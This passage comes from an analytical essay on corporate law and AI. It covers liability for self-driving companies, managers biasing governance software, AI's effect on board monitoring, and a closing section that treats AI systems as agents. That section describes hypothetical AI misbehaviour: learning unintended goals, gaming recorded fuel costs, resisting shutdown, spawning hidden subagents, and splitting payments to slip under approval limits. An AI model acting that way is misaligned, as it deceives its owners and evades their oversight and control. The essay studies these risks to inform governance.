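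Their argument also raises a problem for Armour and Eidenmüller's proposal to apply the special rules only to fully self-driving companies. A parent company could appoint one human manager with almost nothing to do and claim that the subsidiary was no longer self-driving. To prevent this, lawmakers would need to define a self-driving company by who actually makes its decisions, or apply the rules to every company.

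Schley, a critic of unlimited liability, calls this "a phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. Hansmann and Kraakman cite asbestos, which had bankrupted eleven major companies by 1991. One of them, Johns-Manville, put $1.7 billion into a trust for its victims. The trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, leaving claims worth an estimated $6 billion. Counting bankruptcies also understates the problem, because victims who know that a company has limited assets will often settle for less than their claims are worth. Tobacco and waste companies had also said publicly that they used subsidiaries to avoid liability.

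It is less clear that pro rata liability would work in practice. Hansmann and Kraakman defended it against a largely procedural objection in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, their reply to two early critics. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that existing rules on which courts can hear a case, and which law they must apply, would prevent individual American states from adopting it. She thought federal law could impose it.

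LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, objects that victims might have to bring thousands of lawsuits, one against each shareholder. LoPucki would instead hold liable whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, so that one lawsuit would usually be enough. This rule works for the taxi subsidiary, because the parent chose how to run it, but it would be much harder to apply to a company that no human controls.

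Armour and Eidenmüller find the case for pro rata shareholder liability convincing in principle but worry that it could discourage investment in new technology. They also expect that finding shareholders who can pay will become harder, since owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies. Compulsory insurance has an advantage for victims because the company can't register until its insurer is known.

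### The company that sold the software

A self-driving company may buy its software from a vendor that has more money than it does. Armour and Eidenmüller would still make the company liable. The company decides which algorithms to use, where to use them and how they work together, and it takes the profits. Armour and Eidenmüller therefore think the company is likely to be the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Making that party pay is generally efficient, since it will take a precaution whenever the precaution costs less than the harm it prevents.

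Their proposal is partly a reply to Petrin's *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019), a thought experiment about companies managed by AI. Armour and Eidenmüller cite it for the option of focusing liability on the vendors of decision-making software. Petrin expected such software to take over the work of both directors and managers. In his summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), he wrote that properly programmed software would drastically reduce agency costs. If so much depends on the programming, that is a reason to hold the programmer liable when something goes wrong. One vendor may also supply hundreds of firms, so correcting the software once could protect everyone those firms might injure.

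Another rule would make a vendor liable only for what its customer cannot pay. *Liability for Robots* describes a version of this idea by Hay and Spier (2005), in which the maker of a dangerous product pays if the user who caused the harm is insolvent. In the illustrative example, the vendor would owe the remaining $8 million. It would have a reason to check customers' assets and insurance before selling to them, or to charge more if they had too little.

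Armour and Eidenmüller's second objection to vendor liability is that courts would have to disregard the limits on liability in the vendor's contract with the company. Such limits are a problem for companies that buy AI systems. The National Law Review warned in 2025 that these companies could be fully responsible for failures "they could not control or predict." But an outsider such as a cyclist never signed the contract, and its terms would not ordinarily prevent her from suing the vendor. The objection is therefore much weaker for outsiders than for the company.

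The company that uses a system is not always the one that can prevent harm most cheaply. Armour and Eidenmüller acknowledge in a footnote that, for self-driving cars, the manufacturer can. In their own taxi example, the answer would therefore depend on what caused the accident. The manufacturer could probably have prevented it more cheaply if the car failed to recognise a cyclist, but the taxi company probably could have if the booking algorithm kept a car on the road when it was due for service. By 2026, Petrin expected responsibility to rest with developers, manufacturers or the firms using the system, depending on the case.

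### Competition for lax company law

A company may be able to avoid a country's rules, whatever they are, by registering somewhere else. Armour and Eidenmüller predict that countries will compete for AI investment, which would give the company more places to choose from. They give the example of Switzerland, which feared that Zug, its centre for cryptocurrency firms, would lose business to countries with even laxer laws.

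Some countries try to prevent this by applying the law of the place where a company's day-to-day management happens, an approach known as the real seat theory. A company with human managers would usually have to move them to change that place, but a self-driving company could locate its management wherever it was registered.

Armour and Eidenmüller call it naive to expect countries to cooperate voluntarily just because self-driving companies might pose a global threat. They think binding common rules are realistic only within a body such as the European Union, and recommend that international organisations draft model laws for other countries to adopt. They advise Delaware against joining the race. They suggest it might instead offer AI developers useful legal tools and try to show that the market can solve the problem without more regulation.

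LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, is much more pessimistic about the same competition, arguing that its main effect is to deregulate companies and protect that deregulation from democratic control. If companies do not want regulation and can choose who regulates them, the competition will lead to "no meaningful regulation at all". Shawn Bayern, a law professor who showed how someone could give an algorithm control of a company, had said that legislatures could easily change the law if they disliked the result. LoPucki replies that most founders would then register their companies elsewhere.

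According to LoPucki, governments would at least have to regulate the programming of advanced AI directly, prohibit algorithms from controlling companies, make every company reveal its real owners, and trace money across borders in real time. LoPucki doubts that they could do all this before wealthy and powerful companies without human controllers emerged. Such companies might defend themselves politically, since American companies have a constitutional right to spend money to influence elections.

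LoPucki has evidence for the argument's claim about hidden owners. Researchers led by J. C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. These results support Armour and Eidenmüller's concern that victims could not find the shareholders. They provide no evidence that algorithms have taken control of companies, which remained a prediction.

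The race also threatens compulsory insurance if it is only a condition of registering a company, because a taxi company could avoid it by registering abroad. But a city can demand proof of insurance before a car uses its streets, wherever the car's owner is registered. Local rules like this would work for taxis, nuclear plants and other businesses with a physical location. They would be less effective against an online business that could serve customers from anywhere.

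Several alternatives avoid the problem in a similar way. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that shareholder liability belongs to tort law rather than corporate law, and LoPucki's proposed federal statute would cover every company doing business in the United States. States now earn fees by offering companies generous limited liability, while accident victims bear the cost. Verstein would change the states' incentives by making them bear it instead. If rules tied to the place of harm prove more durable, much of the protection for outsiders may come from outside corporate law, even though corporate law creates part of the danger.

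### What lawmakers have done since

The European Union has acted on liability, as Armour and Eidenmüller expected, but has not adopted their scheme. Petrin calls the EU a leader in the area because of its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 and its reform of the Product Liability Directive, the 1985 law whose state-of-knowledge defence Armour and Eidenmüller criticised. The revised directive extends the definition of a product to software and AI systems. A victim need not prove that the producer was negligent, but the product must have been defective.

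European law is closer to vendor liability than to Armour and Eidenmüller's proposal. If a taxi company buys a defective driving system, the EU's product liability directive is aimed mainly at the producer. It largely doesn't cover the company's own decisions, such as how many taxis to run and how often to service them. And if the system worked as its designers intended but the company gave it a bad goal, the victim might not be able to identify a defective product.

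In the United States, the proposed AI LEAD Act of 2025 contains provisions on liability, but victims do not have to wait for a new statute. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that ordinary tort law applies to software unless another law excludes it. Courts are still working out how to apply it to AI. *Built to Blame*, a review by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes a debate over whether to treat AI as a product and look for defects in its design or warnings, or to treat it as a service and look at the conduct of the people who built and used it.

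Petrin wrote in May 2026 that strict liability regimes designed specifically for AI "remain theoretical thus far". He notes that even ordinary strict liability for products can depend on whether the danger was foreseeable. An American victim may therefore still have to prove much of what Armour and Eidenmüller's rule was meant to spare victims from proving.

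## The objection that people still control the systems

The case for refocusing corporate law on outsiders rests partly on the prediction that conflicts between managers and shareholders will matter less. Enriques and Zetzsche (2020), in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, reject that prediction. They argue that managers can use software to serve their own interests as long as they choose or control it. Their term "CorpTech" refers to technology for governing a company, including tools that set executives' pay, find candidates for senior jobs and look for breaches of the law.

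### The prediction that boards would become unnecessary

Enriques and Zetzsche were mainly answering writers they call "tech proponents", including Hamdani, Hashai and colleagues. In passages that Enriques and Zetzsche quote, *Technological progress and the future of the corporation* (2018) suggests that algorithms might come to make better governance decisions than individuals, because they process more information and lack biases and "side interests". Boards could then spend less time monitoring managers and more on strategic advice. David Yermack, a professor at New York University, expected companies to record their transactions on a blockchain, a shared database that is hard to falsify. Anyone could then draw up a company's accounts at any time, and shareholders would depend less on auditors and directors.

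Enriques and Zetzsche reply that this compares an ideal machine with real people. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised the similar habit of judging real markets against an unattainable ideal. Lawyers now call this the nirvana fallacy. A fair test would compare the software alone with a board of people who also use the software.

Part of their case is dated because it concerns the limits of technology in 2020. They thought machines would struggle to bargain with shareholders or judge an ethical question, and cited a Google assistant that could book a barber's appointment as an early step towards social skill. They accepted that better data would probably fix some of the other faults they listed. But their argument about conflicts of interest applies even to software that works perfectly.

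Hamdani and colleagues thought the monitoring board might keep only one job, choosing the algorithms. Enriques and Zetzsche argue that the conflict reappears in that choice.

### How a manager can taint good software

Enriques and Zetzsche use executive pay as their main example. A committee of independent directors usually sets it with advice from consultants, and scholars disagree about whether the results are excessive. If this method is flawed, Enriques and Zetzsche see little reason to expect an algorithm to do better. The algorithm might use all the available information to devise the package that best suits whoever controls the process.

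Suppose the chief executive of the delivery company can choose between two pay systems. Both look up what other companies pay their chief executives and recommend the median. The first system uses companies of similar size, where the median is $2 million. The second adds some much larger companies, which raises the median to $3 million. She buys the second system. The board receives a recommendation that matches the median exactly, with no sign that she had any part in it, and the shareholders pay her an extra $1 million a year.

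An auditor checking the calculations would find no mistake in either system. The chief executive got what she wanted by choosing which companies counted as similar, without having to alter any code. Real products require the same choice. Equilar, which sells software for setting pay, scores executives' pay against that of executives at similar companies.

Enriques and Zetzsche expect software suppliers to know who makes the purchase in each company and to design products that this person will like. If managers buy the software, a supplier can win business by offering settings that favour managers, even if no one asks for them.

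Software that reliably follows instructions makes the problem worse, because it will apply the list of companies every year, whereas a human consultant might object to the list or mention it to a director. Armour and Eidenmüller's claim that algorithms faithfully pursue set goals therefore does little to answer this objection.

Managers can also shape what the board sees, because they usually control the company's data and the programs that turn it into reports. An experienced director may know when to distrust a chief executive's presentation, but Enriques and Zetzsche fear that she will find it harder to question figures from a supposedly objective machine. The executives could then control her decisions without her suspecting it.

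### Why competition and shareholders may not fix it

A supplier could try to build a reputation for software that protects shareholders. Enriques and Zetzsche think this would work best for standard products. But a pay system has to fit one firm and its executives, so the supplier needs information that only the managers have, and outsiders cannot easily tell how the managers influenced the result. Investors also have no accepted coding standards for checking the supplier's work. Enriques and Zetzsche expect a few large suppliers to dominate the market, as has happened with other kinds of software.

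Shareholders could try to monitor the managers directly, but they would still lack information because companies keep some facts secret from competitors. Apple, for example, refused to publish sales figures for its watch even though investors would have valued them.

Shareholders would also have little reason to study the information they did have. Suppose an index fund owns 5 percent of the delivery company and spends $100,000 working out how to vote. If its vote raises the company's value by $1 million, the fund gains $50,000, while the other shareholders, including rival funds, gain $950,000 without sharing the expense. Voting software would lower the cost, but Enriques and Zetzsche expect the firms that already advise investors on voting to build it, and they doubt that its advice would be much better tailored to each company.

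Technology might even give boards more to do. An activist investor, who buys shares in order to press for changes, will act if the expected return exceeds the cost of research, trading and persuading the company. Tech proponents expected greater transparency to reduce the return. Enriques and Zetzsche point out that technology should also make research and trading cheaper, so there may be more activists. Boards would then have to negotiate with them, since an investor who wants the chief executive removed will get a better hearing from an independent director than from the chief executive.

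### Their remedies and their concession

Enriques and Zetzsche want a board committee to oversee CorpTech. It would monitor negotiations with software suppliers, review the settings of important algorithms and perhaps have a say in how the company pays its own programmers. Managers would still select the software, because leaving that to the committee might slow the business down. Listed companies would also have to disclose how they govern these systems, including whether any director has technical expertise.

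They would not make companies publish their code, because competitors could copy it and outsiders could learn little from it without the company's data. They also oppose requiring a licence for each product. A regulator might test an algorithm in a controlled trial, but the algorithm could behave differently in use, and if it kept learning, the results would soon be out of date.

In the pay example, a committee with access to the settings could notice the much larger companies on the list. But its members would need to know where to look, and Enriques and Zetzsche admit that independent directors have limited information and imperfect incentives. The committee's remit is also hard to define. The bank Wells Fargo admitted to opening about 3.5 million accounts without its customers' knowledge, a fraud that began in retail sales. A committee that looked only at governance software would probably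 have missed it.

They concede that the core problems of corporate governance may disappear if humans hand control of companies to machines, "but by then humans will have more pressing issues to worry about". Armour and Eidenmüller make a similar prediction for a company with no human managers. The condition is hard to meet, since a person who can still replace the software or rewrite its goals has not given up control. The machines would also need to have no conflicting goals of their own.

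### Ferreira and Li's model of the boardroom

AI may weaken the board even if a manager does not bias the software in her favour. Ferreira and Li (2026) reach this conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, using a two-period mathematical model of a chief executive and a board.

The shareholders choose how independent the board will be, which determines how likely it is to dismiss a chief executive who seems weak. The board hires a chief executive and offers her a bonus for success. She works to find an opportunity, such as an acquisition, and tries to assess it. Nobody knows how able she is or how hard the problem is, and she has an even chance of assessing it correctly. She can check her answer, and if it is wrong, she can ask the board for help, secretly ask an AI system, or keep the wrong answer.

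The board gives good advice, but a chief executive who asks for it reveals that she could not solve the problem herself. Without AI, a chief executive who has failed once has a one in three chance of solving the next problem alone, compared with one in two for a newcomer, so a tough board will replace her. But if she keeps quiet, the board never learns about the opportunity and cannot help. Shareholders may do best with a fairly friendly board that sometimes keeps a weak chief executive, because she will then be willing to ask for advice.

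She asks the board if:

(*s* − *k*) × *w* ≥ *p* × *B*

Here *s* is the chance of success with the board's help, *k* is the AI system's chance of solving a problem she could not, *w* is her bonus, *p* is the chance that the board dismisses her for asking, and *B* is what keeping the job is worth to her apart from pay. The left side is what she gains by asking the board rather than the AI system, and the right side is what she risks.

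If a correct decision is worth $100 million, then in Ferreira and Li's illustrative example the chief executive's job is worth $4.8 million to her, the effort of finding an opportunity costs her $2 million, and the board's help succeeds 60 percent of the time. Without AI, the best bonus is $4 million. Asking the board for help brings her $2.4 million on average, so she will ask as long as the chance of dismissal is no more than 50 percent.

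Now suppose she has an AI system that can solve 20 percent of the problems she cannot. Consulting it brings her $0.8 million on average, so the board's advice is worth only $1.6 million more. To keep her asking the board, the chance of dismissal must fall to 33 percent. But a safer job also makes effort more worthwhile, so the firm can cut her bonus to $3.3 million. With a smaller bonus, she has less reason to seek good advice, so the chance of dismissal must fall further, to 28 percent.

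AI can also work as a tool that improves her own judgment. She then succeeds more often, and the firm can motivate her with an even smaller bonus, which again requires a friendlier board. The last row of the table adds a tool that multiplies her ability by 1.5:

| AI available to the chief executive | Bonus for success | Chance of dismissal if she asks for help | Expected profit over two periods |
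|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0 million | 50% | $156.5 million |
| Solves 20% of the problems she cannot | $3.3 million | 28% | $156.3 million |
| Also improves her own judgment | $2.7 million | 23% | $170.0 million |

Weaker monitoring does not always make shareholders poorer. They lose about $0.2 million in the second row, but in the third they gain far more from better decisions than they lose from a weaker board. The chief executive is no better off in either case, because lower pay cancels out the benefit of a safer job. Ferreira and Li chose the numbers to draw their graphs, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size.

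In the second row, the chief executive never takes the AI system's advice, because the shareholders have made the board friendly enough that she asks the board instead. The option of secretly asking AI is enough to weaken governance, so counting how often chief executives use AI could miss the effect.

Giving the board AI does not necessarily stop monitoring from falling. If AI makes directors better advisers, the chief executive has more reason to consult them, and shareholders can choose a tougher board. But if AI improves the board's advice and the AI system's own answers equally, monitoring still falls because the bonus falls. In a post for ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, Ferreira says AI is unlikely to favour directors enough to reverse the effect, since chief executives use it daily and most independent directors work part-time.

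Using AI to discover the chief executive's problems without her help makes no difference in the model, because the shareholders have already given her enough reason to report them. It would make a difference if the board could prove that she had hidden something and penalise her for it under her contract, but the model does not allow this.

The result depends heavily on other assumptions. The board's advice must be better than the AI system's, or the chief executive would stop asking for it and a friendly board would not benefit shareholders. This assumption becomes harder to make as AI improves. The model also caps severance pay. Without a cap, the firm could keep a tough board and still make her candid by promising her enough severance, provided that replacing a weak chief executive was worth more to the firm than the job was to her. Ferreira and Li defend the cap by pointing to American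 tax penalties on large severance payments.

They have no data on boards, but they cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in which people largely stopped admitting they did not know an answer once AI advice was available. Participants answered more questions, were right less often and became more confident. The results support the idea that AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance, though the participants' jobs did not depend on a board's opinion of them.

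As a remedy, Enriques and Zetzsche want independent directors to watch managers' software more closely, but the model also implies that managers may tell a tougher committee less. A company would have to make it safe for managers to report problems while still punishing those who rig a pay system.

### Influence from the companies that supply AI

Even with an honest chief executive and a capable committee, the software's developers may influence it. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, gives the name "shadow principals" to the developers who design, build and market AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for their users. Lee describes the developers' influence as persistent and extensive but incomplete, and hard for users to see. Agency law, the law on when one person acts for another, lacks adequate tools for this situation, and Lee would adapt the existing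 tools rather than abandon them.

In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) include advertisers and platforms among the shadow principals. An agent may appear to work for its user while giving weight to the shadow principals' interests, and the user may have an "illusion of 'exclusive control'". Stocker and Lehr suggest that companies could move advertising money from websites into AI development, since an agent that shops for people does not look at advertisements.

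Suppose the delivery company rents a purchasing agent from a platform that also sells tyres. When two tyres are almost equally good, the agent chooses the platform's own. If this adds 1 percent to a $10 million annual bill, the company loses $100,000 a year. Nobody at the company has a conflict of interest, and each purchase looks reasonable on its own. The committee could find the pattern only by comparing many purchases with what an independent buyer would have chosen.

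Enriques and Zetzsche's objection also applies outside the firm. They ask whether the person who selects or controls the technology has a conflict of interest, and that person may work for the supplier. The system has no misaligned goal of its own here, because the platform company intended the result.

Large firms are less exposed than consumers. Stocker and Lehr expect users with money, data and technical skill to build or customise their own systems, while others depend on standard products. Stocker and Lehr in their essay, and Lee in a legal analysis, explain how suppliers can gain influence, but they don't measure how much business suppliers divert. Small companies are probably most at risk, because they may have neither a technical team nor enough bargaining power to inspect the systems they rent.

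### Was managing conflict ever the whole purpose?

The objection so far challenges the claim that AI will reduce agency costs, but not the premise that corporate law exists largely to control them. Under some theories, corporate law has other purposes, which would remain even if software made every manager loyal.

Hansmann and Kraakman, in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), emphasise asset partitioning, the separation that stops the founder's personal creditors from seizing the delivery company's trucks. Without company law, the founder could try to make each of those creditors promise to leave the trucks alone, but he could undermine the arrangement by borrowing from someone new without asking for the same promise. Company law solves this problem by giving the company's creditors first claim on its assets, ahead of all the founder's personal creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman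 argue that people could create most other features of a company by contract, but not asset partitioning.

A company run entirely by AI would need this separation just as much, because its lenders would still care who could take its assets. It also lets a parent company hold each taxi in a separate subsidiary, so that people injured by one taxi can't collect from the subsidiaries that own the others. Corporate law would therefore still serve an important private purpose alongside any new duty to protect outsiders.

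Blair and Stout's *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999) gives the board a different role. Suppose an engineer spends five years learning the delivery company's unusual routing system while investors pay for depots that suit no other business. Together they produce a $3 million surplus, but nobody can tell how much each contributed. If they fix their shares in advance, each has a reason to contribute less. If they wait, they may waste much of the surplus fighting over it. Blair and Stout argue that the engineer and investors do better to give control to a board that stands above them and balances their interests for the good of the firm.

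An AI system could take over this role only if the engineer and the investors trusted it to divide the surplus fairly. If the investors wrote its goals, the engineer would have little reason to spend five years learning skills that no other employer wanted. The theory therefore helps explain why Armour and Eidenmüller expect goal specification to be controversial. But Stephen Bainbridge, a corporate law scholar, argues that the theory fits few companies, and shareholders alone usually elect the directors who are supposed to balance everyone's interests.

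A third view, from *Principal Costs*, is that investors cause losses when they exercise control, just as managers do, and that each firm should choose the structure with the lowest combined losses. A sole proprietor has no manager to cheat her, but she may make poor decisions. If shareholders instructed an obedient AI system directly, they would avoid most agency costs but bear the full cost of their own mistakes. They might order the delivery company to skip repairs for a year, with no manager to talk them out of it.

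Armour and Eidenmüller describe core corporate law as a response to both agency and coordination problems between investors and managers. But they focus mostly on the agency problems when they predict that the law will become more public. Coordination problems remain a reason for lawmakers to help private parties organise a business.

### What Armour and Eidenmüller already accept

The two sides mostly agree about companies that people still run. Armour and Eidenmüller expect strategic agency costs from the few people who control a firm's AI. Enriques and Zetzsche cite Armour and Eidenmüller's proposed data governance committee as similar to their own. Armour, Enriques and colleagues had earlier written, in *Putting technology to good use for society* (2018), that the incentives of people who design a firm's monitoring systems would probably matter more.

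They disagree more about companies without human managers. Armour and Eidenmüller think the choice of goals will then matter more than traditional agency problems, but the person choosing may have a conflict of interest. In the driverless taxi fleet, the parent company's executives decide what each subsidiary should pursue. If their bonuses depend on the number of trips, they may tell the algorithms to maximise trips, including ones that lose money. The parent's shareholders then lose even though the subsidiaries have no disloyal managers. Because the conflict is now within the parent, directors' duties and shareholders' votes are still necessary there.

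Armour and Eidenmüller's prediction is therefore more plausible for a fully algorithmic company that no human can redirect than for the self-driving subsidiaries they expect to appear first. Enriques and Zetzsche call fully algorithmic companies arguably a fringe phenomenon and focus on firms that people still control.

They also want less regulation. They describe compulsory insurance for self-driving companies as indirect licensing, which they worry would discourage innovation and leave open the question of who supervises the private supervisors. They would rather let boards experiment while requiring companies to disclose what they do. Disclosure can help shareholders, who can vote against the directors or sell their shares, but it does much less for a cyclist the company has injured. Their case against regulating CorpTech therefore doesn't answer most of the case for compulsory insurance.

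## The objection that the AI workforce is itself an agent

Enriques and Zetzsche's objection would hold even if every system did exactly what the person controlling it wanted. A second objection is that some systems may not. It challenges the second step of Armour and Eidenmüller's argument, which is that the algorithms that replace managers do as they are told. If training can leave a system with a goal that nobody set, replacing managers with software gives the shareholders a new agent and does not solve the agency problem.

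Suppose the delivery company replaces its forty depot managers, its dispatchers and its buyers with an AI workforce, meaning AI systems that do the firm's managerial and operating work. The owners still delegate most decisions, and they still have less information about each decision than the system that made it. All three of Jensen and Meckling's agency costs could reappear. The owners would pay to monitor the systems, the supplier would pay for assurances such as test certificates, and some losses would occur despite both.

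"Agent" here means, as in economics, a party whose decisions another party depends on. Software is not an agent under American agency law, which requires a person, an organisation or some other entity with legal capacity, but the objection does not depend on legal agency.

### Familiar problems with a new kind of agent

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) treats the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people really want, as a form of the principal-agent problem. Legal scholars used to reject the comparison. Margaret Jane Radin wrote in 2000 that computers "do not embezzle", and Armour and Eidenmüller's trust in the fidelity of automated decisions belongs to the same tradition. Kolt replies that scholars like Radin were writing decades before recent advances in AI agents. He finds that these agents present the same difficulties owners have long had with people.

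One problem is a lack of information. Before the delivery company installs a general-purpose assistant, it may not know whether the assistant can negotiate a fuel contract, just as an employer can't be sure what a job applicant can do. Afterward, it may not be able to tell whether a better price was available. A human agent has a legal duty to tell the principal important facts, including her own breaches of duty. It seems reasonable to expect the same of an AI system, but Kolt points out that researchers don't yet have a reliable way to find out what a system "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

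Another difficulty is that an AI agent needs discretion to be useful. Kolt borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platform to use, what to sell or how to advertise it. The user could add rules, but she could not foresee every situation, and she would gain little by delegating if the agent asked her about each decision. Some researchers propose training systems to be unsure of what their users want, so that they ask more often. This would reduce the risk of a bad guess but take more time.

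Armour and Eidenmüller expected that it would become possible to define a company's goal for an algorithm precisely and in advance. Kolt's example makes this doubtful for any system with a broad job. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, explains that a principal's control is incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". An algorithm that pursued set goals precisely and thoroughly would be close to such an automaton. But owners who want a system to use its judgment must accept that it may judge differently from them.

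Loyalty is harder to assess. A human agent must not profit personally from the principal's business, help the other side in a deal, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property and secrets for other purposes. Kolt finds only "limited (though growing)" evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest. He argues the agents can still fail to serve their users, for example by using confidential information for marketing or to train new models. In those examples the developer may be the one who benefits, so they support the earlier objection about suppliers more than this one.

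AI agents can also create or hire other agents. AutoGPT, an early and rather unreliable system built on OpenAI's GPT-4, could start other agents to help with a task. Human agents can normally appoint subagents only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach her. If the delivery company's purchasing system starts another agent to find tyres, the owners may not know it exists. The owners would also need to decide whether the new agent should report problems to them or only to the purchasing system, which might be causing those problems.

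Kolt's analysis covers several kinds of failure, and he says the trouble with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation. A customer service system that misstates the company's refund policy may have received a question unlike those in its training. Armour and Eidenmüller already accept that algorithms make mistakes and that people may give them bad goals, so to refute their second step, a critic has to show that systems can pursue misaligned goals.

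### Where another goal could come from

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make that stronger claim in *How to Count AIs*. They write that today's AI systems pursue "their own goals", and that these goals differ from what the systems' builders and users want. They explain this by following a language model through its training.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text and has no particular goal, except perhaps prediction. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and ethical guidelines by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and the model generalises from these examples. Arbel and colleagues compare this to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room. The owner hopes the puppy has learned not to urinate anywhere indoors, but it may have learned the rule only for the living room.

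The developer also trains the model on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs and programming tasks. The model gets a reward for reaching the right answer, so it learns to keep trying other approaches when one fails. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a lot of this training seems to make models inclined to pursue objectives, as well as able to. That inclination would make a wrongly learned goal more troublesome, because the system would look for a way around whatever blocked it.

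When the delivery company uses the model, the model receives the company's request, the provider's standing instructions and perhaps stored memories of earlier work. The model's goals depend on all of these and on its training. Arbel and colleagues argue that nobody fully controls or observes the combination.

The phrase "their own goals" covers two different things. A system asked to cut fuel costs might decide to renegotiate the fuel contract first. That is its own goal only in the sense that any contractor chooses how to do a job, and owners want it to make such choices. It might instead learn to lower recorded fuel costs by moving some of the spending into another account. Only this second kind of goal contradicts Armour and Eidenmüller's second step. The account of training shows how such a goal could arise, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

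Arbel and colleagues also argue that careful owners cannot deal with the problem alone. They imagine a legal system in which courts could hold only Wal-Mart liable if one of its employees went on a killing spree. The company can screen applicants and supervise staff, but it cannot read their minds or watch everyone all the time. The employee knows his own plans and can prevent the crime simply by not committing it. They conclude that the law needs ways to influence AI systems directly, and they propose a new legal entity for that purpose, the algorithmic corporation.

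Comparing the AI workforce to a human employee works well as a description of what the company knows, but less well as an argument about punishment, because the employee, unlike the AI, has money, freedom and a reputation to lose.

### What the tools of corporate law would act on

Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will carry over easily to AI agents, because people developed these methods for other people. This doubt applies more strongly to some of corporate law's tools than to others.

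#### Pay

A bonus motivates a manager who already wants money, but "robots don't necessarily care about money", as Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey observed in a 2019 article that Kolt quotes. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is the reward it receives in training, which changes what the system tends to do rather than appealing to wants it already has. Training can therefore be more effective than pay if the developer rewards the right thing, but like pay, it encourages whatever behaviour raises the measured score.

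An engineer could try to make a system value having its own money so that the company could pay it. The philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. A purchasing system that valued money might accept a bribe, so it would lose the immunity to bribery that made it attractive.

#### Dismissal

Dismissing a manager removes her from the job and frightens other managers into behaving better. Switching off an AI system removes it, but the company gains little if it installs another copy of the same model. Removal can also be expensive. If the dispatch system runs the whole fleet and the company would lose $400,000 a day without it, the owners may tolerate a system they suspect of wasting $1,000 a day, at least until they have a replacement ready.

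The threat would influence a system only if continuing to run mattered to its goals, but such a system would also have a reason to resist being switched off. Kolt warns that designing systems to value their own freedom could therefore disable one of the main ways of stopping them. Takeovers have the same limitation. A buyer can replace the software after acquiring the company, but the prospect of a takeover would not change the behavior of software that is indifferent to being replaced.

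#### Personal liability

A director who breaches her duties may have to compensate the company with her own money, but an AI system has none. If the purchasing system overpays by $200,000 and the company somehow wins a judgment against it, the company can collect only from its own accounts. Imprisonment is no more useful as a sanction against an AI system.

Lemley and Casey argue that a legal penalty can deter a robot only if someone has included the penalty's cost in the robot's algorithm. The penalty then acts on the firm or the developer, who must decide to include that cost and succeed in doing so. The company might sue its supplier, but the contract may limit what it can recover. Arbel and colleagues propose an entity meant to give AI systems something to lose.

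#### Duties of loyalty

The law's open-ended instruction to act loyally influences a person through her conscience as well as her fear of a lawsuit. A developer can include the same words in a language model's instructions, and the model can apply them to situations nobody foresaw. But the words help only if the model already prioritizes them over whatever else it learned to pursue. Kolt writes that translating the duty of loyalty into a form that works for AI is, on some level, the alignment problem.

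He collects some more specific proposals that would require a system to reveal possible conflicts of interest, keep its user's information confidential, and justify its actions under a presumption that it had been disloyal. The last requirement would help owners if they could check the justification against independent records, but they would learn much less if the system also supplied the records.

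Courts would also have difficulty applying Delaware's duty of oversight to an AI director, because the duty depends on good faith, which requires a state of mind that Armour and Eidenmüller think an AI director lacks.

#### Reputation

A director may behave well because she wants other boards to hire her, or because she would be ashamed to behave badly. Although software has no career, its developer wants to keep customers and so has a reason to make it behave well. Kolt cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's argument that AI producers may be highly sensitive to reputational damage and could perhaps train their systems to take it into account. Reputation has this effect only if customers notice what went wrong and blame the right product. A model's good record is also weaker evidence of how its successor will behave, since the successor may have been trained differently, than a director's record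 is of her conduct in her next job.

#### Monitoring

Monitoring can detect a bad payment whether or not the payer fears detection, so it does not depend entirely on human motives. Kolt's doubts about it are mostly practical. AI agents may act too fast and too often for people to follow, and some of their decisions are hard to judge even with plenty of time. He quotes the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on how awkward it is to ask humans to check systems that are supposed to outperform them.

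Suppose the purchasing system makes 20,000 decisions a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. One reviewer can check 160 in an eight-hour day, so checking them all would take 125 people, which would defeat the purpose of automation. If one decision in 1,000 diverts money, a single reviewer checking a random sample would still see a case about every six days. By then the system will have made about 125 such decisions, and the reviewer can stop the next one only if she recognises that the decision in front of her diverts money.

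The company could have a second AI system check all 20,000. Researchers are working on this, and it may be the only affordable way to monitor at that scale. But Kolt notes that the checking system can have the same faults as the system it checks, and its failures could do more damage if people trusted it too much. He adds that monitoring finds problems without punishing or preventing them. This limitation matters less for software if the owners can correct or switch off whatever they catch.

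Some controls work almost as well on a machine as on a human agent because they limit the agent's power, whatever its goals. For example, a bank can refuse any payment over $50,000 that a director has not approved, and a court can refuse to recognise a merger on which the shareholders never voted. These limits leave gaps, because a system could make six payments of $49,000, and the person who approves a large payment still depends on the information she is given.

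### What owners can do to software but not to a manager

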